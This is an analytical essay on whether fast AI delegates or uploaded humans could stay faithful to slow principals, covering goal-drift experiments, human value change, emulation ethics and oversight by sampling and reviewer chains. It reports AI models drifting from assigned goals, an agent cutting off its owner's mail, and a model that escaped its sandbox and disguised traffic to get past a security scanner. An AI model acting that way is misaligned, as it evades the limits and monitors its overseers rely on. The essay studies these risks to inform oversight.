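Each of four language models played a portfolio manager at an invented firm. Its instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some stocks served that goal and others served a competing one, such as profit, but none served both. At each step, which represented three months, the model saw new prices and could buy or sell. In one version of the test, the researchers also sent it news stories and emails that favoured the competing goal, but never directly ordered it to change. The drift score was the fall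 in the share of its budget that the model put into stocks serving its assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ran from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that this was the model's only goal and that it should ignore the other one. That remedy would suit a fund better than a citizen, because a delegate told to protect a householder's heating and ignore everything else would be steadier, but it would also move her neighbours to the front of the queue if that protected her heating.

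Some of this drift may also have been reasonable, since the emails came from the fund's stakeholders and employees, and a real manager would probably listen to them. Arike and colleagues say that agents outside the laboratory are unlikely to face such simple either-or goals or such persistent pressure.

Their other main test came closer to the householder's arrangement. The models had to chase profit until the fund reached a set size, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and a record of more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments). Across the models, drift through inaction was larger, because they were worse at selling the profit-making stocks they already held than at choosing new ones. The political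 equivalent would be a delegate that made the right new deals but never left an alliance after its purpose had passed.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions did not explain it. They then restored the phase but replaced the model's own replies with meaningless text, and drift rose with the number of these examples. This suggests that a model tends to continue patterns in the record of its past conduct, but the researchers call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, a delegate that made small departures from its mandate would tend to repeat them.

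Pressure worked best when it appealed to the values that AI companies train into their models. An email explaining how a change of course would help pension funds moved the models more than a blunt demand. All the goals in the experiment came from written instructions, as the householder's mandate would. Arike and colleagues cite separate work in which models tried to protect their trained-in values without being asked. So a delegate might protect the company's values more firmly than hers, and drift towards the company's. The trustees that Fulay and colleagues tested leaned towards those values from the start.

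### Successors, copies and other agents

The householder will probably replace her delegate's model when a better one comes out. Even if that happens every four months, each model serves for more than three centuries of its own time before passing its records to the next. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested what a new model does with a flawed record in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They ran the stock-market simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure to abandon profit, all of these showed practically no drift for 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o mini again drifted.

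The researchers then had each new model take over after 30 steps of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal. The standard versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Qwen3-235B continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason at length before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. Others appeared to identify the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively. In a related test, these models spent new money correctly but kept the old, wrong holdings. Results varied considerably between runs of the same model, so one successful handover would not be strong evidence that the next would succeed.

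In another test, each model followed a profit goal for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the original instructions to favour an emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Sonnet that reasons first usually switched. This is worrying for a principal who amends her delegate's mandate after years of service under the old one. But the researchers did not announce the change, whereas a principal would at least say that she had changed her mind. A model that noticed a mismatch between the instructions and its own history might reasonably have been confused.

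A weaker successor might also drift less if it inherits a well-kept record. In experiments by Arike and colleagues, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had started, though most differences of this kind were not statistically significant.

A busy delegate will also run many copies of itself at once, and these will come to differ because each works on something else. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how, when agents divide up a task, an agent that checks answers may reject ones that already satisfy the overall goal because it gives too much weight to its own part of the job. Similarly, the copy that handles heating might block a bargain that would have left the householder better off overall.

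She might run several copies on the same question and follow the majority. Suppose each of five copies has a 10% chance of having drifted. If they drift independently, the majority goes wrong less than 1% of the time. But if half of that risk comes from something that affects all five at once, the majority goes wrong about 5% of the time, and adding copies won't bring that below 5%. Finnveden and colleagues note that redundancy easily removes uncorrelated errors. But copies of one model share weights, so an argument that persuades one will probably persuade another that hears it. They also read the same council records, and if they confer, one copy's mistake can spread to the rest.

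Drift could be one of the flaws that households share when they rent the same model. If each of 100,000 delegates independently had a 2% chance of drifting in a week, about 2,000 would drift, and the other 98,000 could notice and outvote them. If all the delegates shared a single 2% risk, none would drift in most weeks, but in the other weeks they would all drift at once, leaving no loyal delegates to compare them with.

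Most of what a delegate hears will come from other agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that was keeping a secret for someone other than its owner, which conflicted with obeying its owner. It could have asked that person to change a password, but it disabled its own mail server instead, which also cut off its owner's mail. The agent had come to give serious weight to a stranger's interest, and a council delegate would be dealing with the same colleagues for centuries. If the householder talks to her delegate for an hour a week, it hears from her for one hour in every nineteen years of its own time. Even if her opponents never manipulated it, the delegate could come to find their point of view more familiar than hers, because a good negotiator learns to see the other side's.

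### The same goal in a different world

Suppose that over forty subjective years, or about two weeks of human time, the council replaces power cuts with a market in which homes "lend" heat to the grid at agreed hours. A householder has told her delegate to accept no more than ten hours a winter without power. Under the new system her electricity never goes off, but her house is cold for sixty hours. Even a delegate that has stayed loyal to her has to decide whether the council has broken her limit.

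de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes this problem in general form. An agent predicts and judges the results of its actions through a model of the world, which he calls its *ontology*, and its goal may refer to things in that model. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, its original goal may no longer be well defined, and it has to settle what the goal means before it can plan. He argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for doing this.

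The delegate could follow the words of the mandate and accept the new market, or follow its purpose, presumably a warm house, and oppose the market. It could also try to do what the householder would ask for if she understood the change, and she might like being paid to lend heat. Each choice could arguably count as keeping the same goal.

An intent-aligned delegate would favour the last reading and have a reason to ask her. Finnveden and colleagues observe that an agent that only shared most of her values might not ask. But if the delegate woke her, she would have to rely on its summary of forty years of change, delivered in a few minutes.

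Finnveden and colleagues offer three signs that new information has changed an agent's values and not just informed them. The agent's wishes may contradict something its original version said so clearly that any sensible listener would see the conflict. A less informed version, after hearing a fair summary, may be confident that the later one has broken a rule it never wanted broken. The agent's verdict may also depend on something that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. The researchers warn that it is usually easy to summarise a good decision so that it sounds terrible, so the less informed version should be very sure before it objects.

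That caution has a drawback when change is gradual. Each version of the delegate might accept the next, even though the version from the first evening would be appalled by the hundredth. Comparing the delegate with the original would catch this, except on questions where the original had no view. On lending heat, for example, two honest copies of her delegate could disagree, and neither the mandate nor the snapshot would show which had drifted.

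### A simple model

The effect of speed is easier to see with numbers, and the following ones are purely illustrative. Let *h* be the chance that a delegate drifts in one year of its own time, and assume that it never changes. Let *T* be the number of calendar years until the principal next checks. The chance that the delegate is still faithful at that point is

exp(−*h*·*s*·*T*)

At *s* = 1,000 this gives:

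| Chance of drift per subjective year, *h* | Faithful after a week | After a year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83% | 0.005% | practically 0% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 90% | 67% |
| 0.00001 | 99.98% | 99% | 96% |

A risk of 0.001 a year would be very good in a human employee, who would have a 96% chance of completing a forty-year career without a lapse. A delegate at this speed with the same risk per year of its own time would more likely than not lapse within one calendar year. To be 99% sure that it stays faithful for that calendar year, she needs *h* to be about 0.00001, or one lapse in 100,000 years of service, which is about twenty times as long as people have had writing. A slower delegate would be much less likely to lapse. At 50 times human speed, which *AI 2027* gives its AI researchers, a delegate with *h* = 0.001 has a 95% chance of lasting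 the year.

The formula multiplies *h* by subjective time, so it assumes that risk comes from thinking and talking. If delegates drift mainly because of surprises from the outside world, which moves slowly, the risk over a calendar year would be much smaller. The abrupt changes in *Your Agent May Misevolve* fit poorly with a constant risk, since one bad incident could change a delegate more than an uneventful century. The model also treats drift as all or nothing, although a delegate might drift slightly and still serve its principal well.

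Nobody knows *h*, and that uncertainty changes the result. Suppose half of all designs have *h* = 0.01 and half have *h* = 0.00001. A delegate then has about a 50% chance of staying faithful for a year, because nearly all delegates with the lower *h* do. Putting the average *h* into the formula would give a chance of less than 1%. A delegate that had stayed faithful for a year would almost certainly be one with the lower *h*, so the householder could rely on it with some confidence if she could tell that it had stayed faithful.

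### Hours of evidence

The experiments cover very short periods compared with centuries. The longest tests by Arike and colleagues ran to 100,000 tokens, even counting everything the model read. At the ten words a second that *AI 2027* assumes for human thought, that is about two hours.

Companies have begun to run models for longer than that. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes its staff's first use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's chat system. The model instead followed the public benchmark's own instructions to submit results on a public website. The closed environment it was running in should have prevented this, and earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a way out. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other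 participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

In another case the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised what it was sending and wrote in its comments and reasoning that this was to get past the scanner. OpenAI paused access, tested the model on similar situations and added a monitor that follows entire runs. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

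In both cases, the model kept working on its task but disregarded the limits on how to do it. Neither case shows a model acquiring new goals. A political delegate that disregarded its limits would already be reading its mandate differently. It might keep protecting her heating but forget that it was supposed to ask her about everything else. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. This suggests that ordinary engineering can reduce at least one cause of drift.

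The best-known measure of how long AI systems can work comes from METR, an organisation that tests their abilities. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A subjective century is about 55,000 times longer than 16 hours, or about 12,500 times longer if it includes only working hours, at 2,000 a year. The householder would also want a delegate that succeeds more than half of the time.

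The horizon also measures ability, not loyalty. METR (2026) describes its tasks as a test of the skills that research and software engineering require, so a long horizon shows that a model can finish long jobs, but not whose interests it would serve while doing them. Models may gain the ability before the loyalty. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of 55,000, or just under sixteen doublings, and reach a century in a little over five years. Menon and colleagues point out that models could currently do less harm by deception because they don't hold on to a goal for long, and that agents that resisted drift might also resist correction. A delegate that holds its goal more steadily is therefore safer for the householder only if the goal was right when it became steady.

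Direct evidence of loyalty at this scale would require an enormous trial. If observers see no drift in *N* subjective years, they can be 95% confident that *h* is below about 3/*N*. The 240 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought only the right stocks add up to at most twenty days, at two hours each, so they show only that *h* is below about 55 a year under those conditions. To show that it is below 0.00001 a year, observers would need 300,000 subjective years without a lapse. At *s* = 1,000, three thousand copies could complete those years in about five weeks. But copies of one model are not independent tests of it, and because each would have run for only a century, the trial would miss any fault that takes longer than that to appear.

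## Would an uploaded person be a more faithful representative?

The householder's AI delegate knows what she has told it about herself and has to guess the rest. An uploaded representative would start with everything she remembered and cared about on the day her brain was scanned. When the bloc offered its water deal at two o'clock, the upload would ask how the deal would affect the couple next door, because it would be fond of them too. Nobody would have to write that fondness into a mandate or train it into a model. The upload could also take a position on a subject she had never considered, probably by reasoning much as she would.

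Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, extends this to any number of representatives. He argues that every copy made from a saved emulation initially shares its particular motives and loyalties, though he does not claim that the copies stay alike. Before trusting the copies, people could put them through staged situations and exhaustive psychological tests, and could observe the emulation software directly.

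### What a copy wants for itself

Some of the householder's wishes are about herself, and in her upload these become wishes about the upload. She wants to be warm. Her upload wants to be comfortable too, but it runs in a data centre and has no house to heat. Suppose the council must cut power to either homes or data centres. Ten hours without electricity would give her a cold evening, but at *s* = 1,000 her upload would lose nearly fourteen months of its own time, while colleagues running elsewhere carried on without it.

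The upload might still vote for the homes out of loyalty to the householder. That would depend on how she felt about copies of herself before the scan, and few people have had reason to find out how they feel. Shulman distinguishes a person's "copy-descendants", the future selves that continue from her, from her "copy-siblings", who share an ancestor with her. After the scan, the householder and her upload are copy-siblings. He notes that someone might care only about her copy-descendants. If the householder felt that way, her upload would care about its own future and not about hers.

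Having to earn a living could make an upload and its principal differ even more. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes in detail what an economy of emulations might be like. Emulations are so easy to copy that their wages fall close to the cost of running them, and most of them work most of the time, while humans live comfortably at the margins. A representative in that position would have strong views on the price of computing hardware, which its principal might never have thought about. Hanson also expects a copy to start with exactly the original's memories and mental habits, but to have different experiences from then on.

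### How much people change

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) measured how people's values change in early adulthood (*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*). They questioned 270 people three times at four-year intervals, starting when they were between 20 and 28. The correlation between one round and the next, which would be 1 if everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, averaged 0.69 across ten basic values over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. The young adults came to care more about security, tradition, other people's welfare and power, and less about achievement.

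Values keep changing after that. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels, one of 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years and one of 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. All the values measured in the study changed up to the age of 40, though more slowly than in youth. With age, people cared more about others, security and tradition, and less about success and power.

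For a representative that will live for centuries, the kind of change matters more than the amount. If every change becomes the starting point for the next, changes pile up, and a mind can end up anywhere. If people wobble around a fixed position, an upload might be no further from its original after a thousand years than after ten. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested these two possibilities on 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which asked the same Americans the same questions three times over four years. They predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

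y₃ = α + β·[φ·y₂ + (1 − φ)·y₁]

β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one. If people's answers fluctuate around a fixed position, both earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If changes persist, the second answer is the better predictor and φ rises towards 1.

For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 questions showed no sign of lasting change. One asked whether a woman who had become pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all these changes were noise, about 129 of the 257 should have repeated their new answer in the third survey, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey therefore count about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as having changed their minds for good. The true number is probably a little higher, because the 129 would include some people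 whose change was lasting. If everyone with a lasting change kept the new answer and half of the others repeated it by chance, 37 people, or 1.6%, changed their minds for good.

On most questions, only about one person in a hundred changed their view for good in two years. For general political outlook, there was no evidence of lasting change after the age of 30. These findings concern change within individuals, and Kiley and Vaisey conclude that a society's views change mostly as younger generations replace older ones. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covers 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, reaches the compatible conclusion that change within a person is common but generally small.

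This would be very reassuring if the upload kept living in the householder's street, but the exceptions in Kiley and Vaisey's data came where people's surroundings had changed. Views on gay rights moved while leading politicians were changing their own positions, and confidence in the executive branch moved when a new president took office. Lasting change was also more common for things that other people help to keep in place, such as churchgoing and party membership. An upload would enter a society with new issues and new leaders, and could soon belong to a bloc whose other members it saw every day. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six long-running panels, treats lasting change as a continuing possibility. This fits growing evidence that attitudes and values shift after major life transitions, and being uploaded would be a larger transition than any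 in those panels.

### Past the end of the evidence

Nobody has data on what happens to a person's values beyond one human lifetime. At *s* = 1,000, an upload lives through the 26 years of the longer German panel in nine and a half days, and through sixty years of adult life in about three weeks.

People also tend to underestimate how much they will change within a lifetime. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much they had changed over the past ten years, or how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. The pattern held for personality, values and preferences such as favourite food and best friend. In one experiment, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others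 said they would pay $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier that week.

Christian Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves, without data on how much they had really changed. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues did have a comparison, from another survey that had measured 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. People's remembered change implied an agreement of 0.51 and their predicted change 0.65, so their memories look accurate and they seem to have predicted too little change. But some of the difference between the two sets of scores comes from measurement error, so the real change was probably smaller than 0.52 suggests, and some people may have exaggerated how much they had changed. The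 study has no such comparison for values, so Jarrett's objection still applies to them.

If the illusion is real, the householder would overestimate how long a copy of her present self would suit her, and might appoint it for too many years. Her upload would share the illusion and sincerely promise never to change, but its sincerity would be poor evidence that it would stay the same.

Hanson expects a different problem with age. He argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt, become inflexible as they gain experience of a particular environment. In his book, emulations retire "within a subjective few centuries" because they can no longer compete with younger ones. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he put the limit at roughly one century. At 1,000 times human speed, which he considers typical, a century takes about five weeks and three centuries take less than four months.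 An old upload might keep its principal's values because it had become rigid, while understanding less and less of what the council was discussing.

### A new copy every month

Both problems are reasons to replace the upload before it gets old. Hanson expects emulations to do most of their work through short-lived copies that he calls "spurs". Each spur starts at the beginning of a working day and ends or retires by its close. Shulman proposes that each copy consent to deletion after a limited time, before its values diverge, and that a fresh copy of the same saved state replace it.

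Suppose the householder has a scan at 45 and keeps the result as a snapshot. On the first of each month, the serving copy stops and a new one starts from the snapshot. To see what this gains, assume that an upload makes a lasting change of mind on any given question at about the rate Kiley and Vaisey found for most questions, 1% every two years, and that the rate never varies. At *s* = 1,000:

| A new copy starts every | Each copy lives for | Chance of a lasting change on one question |
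|---|---|---|
| 43 seconds | 12 hours | almost none |
| 35 hours | 4 years | 2% |
| Month | 83 years | 34% |
| Year | 1,000 years | 99% |

The constant rate is a guess, and could be far too high if the upload's views are settled or far too low if its new surroundings unsettle them. Even so, the table shows that a monthly reset is not especially frequent. By the end of the month, the outgoing copy has a subjective age of 128, older than any human has ever been. But resets keep divergence from building up beyond a month. Averaged over the month, the chance that the serving copy has permanently changed its mind on a given question is about 18%, and it is no higher in the tenth year than in the first. Without resets, that chance would pass 90% within six months.

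Each new copy remembers being scanned but knows nothing about the council. If it needs five years to learn the rules, the blocs and the state of current negotiations, the householder has no competent representative for nearly two calendar days, and her opponents know when that will be. She could start each copy early, so that it studies while its predecessor still serves, but she would then be running two copies about 6% of the time. The council's record also keeps growing, so before long each new copy would have to rely on a summary written by the old one.

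The earlier problem of a drifted delegate briefing its successor would be worse here, because the summary's author is an older copy of the reader. Hanson expects copies of one person to trust each other more than people today trust their families. A fresh copy would recognise its own turns of phrase, assume it would have reached the same conclusions, and probably question them less than it would a stranger's. A change of mind could then pass from copy to copy even though each started from the same snapshot.

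Other members would find the copies easy to predict. Each month they would face the same person in the same state, so an argument that worked on her in March would very likely work in April. If they stole the snapshot, they could rehearse on thousands of copies until they found the argument that worked best. Emulations in Hanson's scenario fear such theft, mainly because it could lead to torture, slavery and the loss of their secrets. Colleagues would also be reluctant to do favours for someone who would forget them, and the new copy would have to honour promises it had no memory of making.

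Shulman would address the loss of skill by taking a new snapshot after a copy has learned something useful. The householder could let each copy study for five years, test it, and save the result as the starting point for the next month. After a year, the snapshot would contain sixty years of experience chosen for its value to her, instead of a thousand years of unselected experience. At the same rate of change, the snapshot would have about a 26% chance of having changed its mind on a given question before the next copy began work.

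Her upload would still be no better at negotiating than she is. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about a thousand people, who would be roughly as exceptional as heads of state or Olympic gold medallists, so her upload would be bargaining with them. AI systems might be even harder opponents. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt pointed out that humans can hold only about seven items in mind at once, and software need not share this limit. She could appoint the emulation of a gifted negotiator instead, but it would have that negotiator's values.

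An upload may be more useful for answering questions than for bargaining. In the water deal, her AI delegate had to choose between waking her, which would take two weeks of the council's time, and deciding without her. If the delegate could instead ask a copy of her about the offer, the copy could think for twenty minutes in 1.2 seconds. The AI would still provide the memory and bargaining skill, and the copy would supply the judgement that nobody had written down. Like her, the copy would have to rely on the AI's description of the offer.

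Resets also suit work that benefits from forgetting, such as inspection, though they would put a bargainer at a disadvantage. Shulman imagines two countries that distrust each other enforcing a treaty through joint teams of emulations from both sides. The teams inspect both territories, send only short public messages, and regularly revert to saved states, so neither side need fear that inspectors will take its secrets home.

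### Ending a copy

Emulations may be persons. Shulman's argument doesn't depend on whether they have mental states, but the question matters a lot to anyone who plans to delete them. A copy good enough to represent the householder would have to reproduce most of what goes on in her head when she worries, hopes or changes her mind. If any software can be a person, such a copy is the most likely candidate, and making it more accurate would strengthen the case that it is a person as well as make it more useful.

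Hanson predicts that emulations would see the end of a short-lived copy as choosing not to remember part of their lives, rather than as death. Shulman draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity rather than identity as such. On this view, ending a copy and starting another from last night's save might be no worse than forgetting an evening out. Shulman also cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the traveller dies. As Shulman notes, the survey did not ask about sibling copies, the case that arises here.

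This reasoning is much stronger for a copy reset after twenty minutes than for one reset after a month. The monthly copy has lived for 83 years, nearly twice as long as the householder had when she was scanned, and may have friends and projects that nobody else will continue. Its connections to the snapshot are weak. The reason to reset it is that it may have become someone different, but the more it has changed, the less ending it is like forgetting an evening. If 100,000 households used this arrangement, they would end 1.2 million such lives a year.

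Retired copies could keep running at human speed. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be proportional to its speed, so each would cost about a thousandth as much as the delegate in service. Twelve retirees a year would add 1.2% to the householder's bill after the first year and 12% after the tenth. That seems modest, though the bill would keep rising for as long as she has a delegate. Like her, the retirees would also be at the mercy of a society running a thousand times faster than they do.

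Consent could justify some deletions. Shulman notes that some people would accept deletion for the sake of their values even if they thought of it as death, and compares them to a soldier willing to die for her country. However, the householder consents before the copy exists, and after eighty years the copy may want to withdraw that consent. Letting it refuse would remove the guarantee that the reset was supposed to provide, but forcing it to comply would make it a servant whom she may kill. Competition would make the copy's own consent harder to interpret, because Shulman expects that emulations willing to sacrifice themselves will outcompete the rest, and that people will strengthen this willingness through experiments in education. A mind selected and trained to accept its own deletion will agree to it whether or not deletion harms it.

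If the upload is a person, it also has a claim to a vote, since it lives under the council's rules as much as the householder does. But whoever can pay for hardware can make more copies, so giving every copy an equal vote would let rich people buy majorities. Hanson thinks "one em one vote works badly" and that votes weighted by speed seem feasible, though they would need intrusive monitoring. Speed weighting would be disastrous for humans, who would hold about 0.1% of the votes if every household had one upload at *s* = 1,000.

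If each scanned person had one vote, shared by the original and all her copies, there would be no incentive to make copies for their votes. But the householder and her upload would have to agree on how to use the vote, and they might disagree on the choice between homes and data centres. If she always decides, the upload has no political rights of its own. It would spend centuries in a parliament where it may speak only for her, which would give it a strong motive to let its own interests influence how it represents her. A separate vote would at least give it an honest way to pursue those interests.

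### Which will come first

In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They see a lack of experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms. They think researchers could plausibly capture all aspects of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a bee's, perhaps within the decade and for at most a few hundred million dollars. In their rounded figures, a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human about a million times as many.

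Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping the wiring of a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people check the automated tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and a human brain about 86 billion, so checking a human brain at the same rate would cost roughly 1,200 times as much, or $8–25 trillion. Automation should reduce this enormously, since most of the money would pay for human labor. Even with a complete wiring map, an emulation would also need recordings of the brain's activity.

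The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as likely a few decades away. AI agents already bargain and write opinions for real people, so unless progress in AI stops, AI delegates will arrive long before uploaded ones. Hanson's scenario assumes that emulations will come first, when other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human-level abilities. In the interview, he extrapolated from past progress to estimate that human-level AI would take two to four centuries. The performance of recent language models makes that very hard to believe.

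*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that emulations could supply large amounts of trusted human thinking during the critical period when AI overtakes people. Advanced AI could make emulation possible sooner, because faster thinking would help with tracing and modelling, but laboratories would still have to build and run the microscopes, and that physical work would limit the gain. Emulations would probably arrive too late to represent people when AI delegates first take their seats and councils settle the rules for them.

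Hanson also expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so the householder's first uploaded representative would probably be someone else, perhaps a dead relative or a professional whose character she trusted. She would again have to judge another person's values from the outside, but this person might serve her for centuries.

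## How can a slow person check, correct or replace a fast delegate?

If emulations come too late, the householder will have an AI delegate whose motives she can't know from the inside. She will have to use whatever time she can spare to judge whether it still serves her. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*, in which one party relies on another who knows more about the task and may want something slightly different. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, examines the economics of this problem and the common law on people who act for others, and asks how much of either still works for AI.

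A principal normally controls an agent by choosing it carefully, rewarding good service, watching what it does, and punishing or dismissing it. Choosing carefully still works at *s* = 1,000, and speed helps, because a candidate delegate can spend eleven months of its own time in a mock council overnight. The principal can compare several candidates the next morning. But the mock council can only test them on issues that somebody has thought of.

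Rewards work much less well. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". A bonus would motivate a delegate only if its developers had given it an interest in money, and that interest would create the conflict that bonuses are meant to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they can't do the job, which rewards don't fix.

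Speed hinders monitoring more than it hinders other means of control. Fines and prison may not deter an AI, so the principal must rely on dismissal and on penalties for the people who supplied it. Kolt warns that dismissing an agent that does high-stakes work may cause losses, and that dismissal may fail if the agent can resist being shut down.

AI might also let principals engineer and inspect their agents' motives, which they have never been able to do. Bostrom and Shulman expect this to "eventually make it possible for a principal to have highly aligned agents". They add that exact copies of an agent would provide a great deal of data for predicting its behaviour. But they also say that people would find it hard to verify that an AI was trustworthy, especially one capable of strategic thinking. A household has no means of inspecting a model's motives, so it would have to trust somebody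 who could. Bostrom and Shulman describe chains of trust of this kind, in which each person relies on an authority able to check some AI system.

### One hour a week

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for the US Congress to watch federal agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress inspects samples of an agency's work on its own initiative. With "fire alarms", it sets up procedures for people to complain about an agency, and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that alarms are more efficient, so a Congress that rarely patrols has not necessarily given up control.

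*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes a dispute between scholars who expect expert bureaucrats to mislead legislators systematically, which would make delegation the same as abdication, and those who assume that oversight is enough to prevent this. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) write that congressional committees devote considerable resources to monitoring agencies.

Congress has staff, and the agencies it oversees work at human speed. Suppose the householder spends one hour a week reading about her delegate's work, at 250 words a minute. She reads 15,000 words a week, and the delegate lives through 19 years in that time, so she reads about 780 words for each year of its service. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist, describes an experiment in which AI agents had to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words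 to nearly 10,000 while they achieved almost nothing of substance. Reading it would take about forty minutes of her weekly hour.

She could patrol by reading about a random sample of decisions. Suppose the delegate makes ten decisions a day, counting small ones such as procedural votes, so that it makes 70,000 in a calendar week. Suppose also that 0.1% of them, or 70, violate her mandate. If each decision takes 150 words to describe, she can read about 100 in her hour. The chance that she comes across at least one violation is

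1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, she would have to read about 3,000 decisions, which would take thirty hours. If she reads for one hour a week, she will probably find her first violation within a few months, but she will need thirty weeks to reach a 95% chance. By then the delegate will have served for 575 years of its own time and broken its mandate about 2,100 times.

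Random inspection can also deter violations, but hers would deter very little, because any given violation has one chance in 700 of being in her sample. A delegate that weighed gains against losses would hold back only if its loss from dismissal were more than 700 times its gain from the violation.

She could improve her odds of finding a violation by reading mostly about important decisions. If 60 of the 70 violations fell among the 10% of decisions with the highest stakes, a sample of 100 from that group would have a 58% chance of including at least one. A delegate that knew this could hide its violations among minor decisions, so she should still pick some decisions at random.

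All of this assumes she has an honest record to sample from. Kolt notes that AI agents, unlike human ones, can automatically record their activities in detail, and he discusses proposals for logging, real-time surveillance and identifiers that show when an AI agent took part. Developers can also read the reasoning an agent writes down before it acts, though this may not reflect how it reached its decision. The council's own system should keep the log, because a delegate that kept its own could omit or falsify anything it wanted to hide.

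### Reviewers in between

A slow person could have other AI systems read for her. One adviser could summarise everything, but at 1,000 times human speed it would have as much time to drift as the delegate. Slower reviewers would drift less per calendar year. If the risk of drift is 0.001 for each year of a system's own time, the chance of staying faithful for a calendar year is 37% for the delegate, 90% for a reviewer at 100 times human speed and 99% for one at ten times. If costs are proportional to speed, the two reviewers together would add 11% to her bill.

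Suppose everyone in the chain reads for 40 hours per week of subjective time, and the delegate and each reviewer condense what they have read to a tenth of its length.

| Reader | Speed | Words read per calendar week | Words passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 1,000 | 600 million | 60 million |
| Faster reviewer | 100 | 60 million | 6 million |
| Slower reviewer | 10 | 6 million | 600,000 |
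| Householder, 40 hours | 1 | 600,000 | – |
| Householder, 1 hour | 1 | 15,000 | – |

Each reader in the chain is ten times slower than the one before but can keep up because it receives a tenth as much to read. But the householder would have to read full time. To fit the report into her one hour, the slower reviewer would have to condense it by another factor of 40, and she would see one word for every 40,000 the delegate read.

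What she learns depends on what the reviewers recognise. If each of the three summaries keeps a known violation nine times out of ten, 73% of known violations reach the last report. A remark that nobody recognises as important is kept no more often than any other sentence, so it has a one in ten chance at each step and a one in a thousand chance of getting through all three. For example, her fondness for the couple next door could matter to a clause that no reviewer connected with them.

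The chain also begins with a summary that the delegate wrote about itself. It would be safer for the faster reviewer to read a random tenth of the council's log instead. Even if it recognised only half of the violations it read, it would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of the week's 70. The main benefit of the chain is that an AI reviewer can carry out the thorough patrol that she can't.

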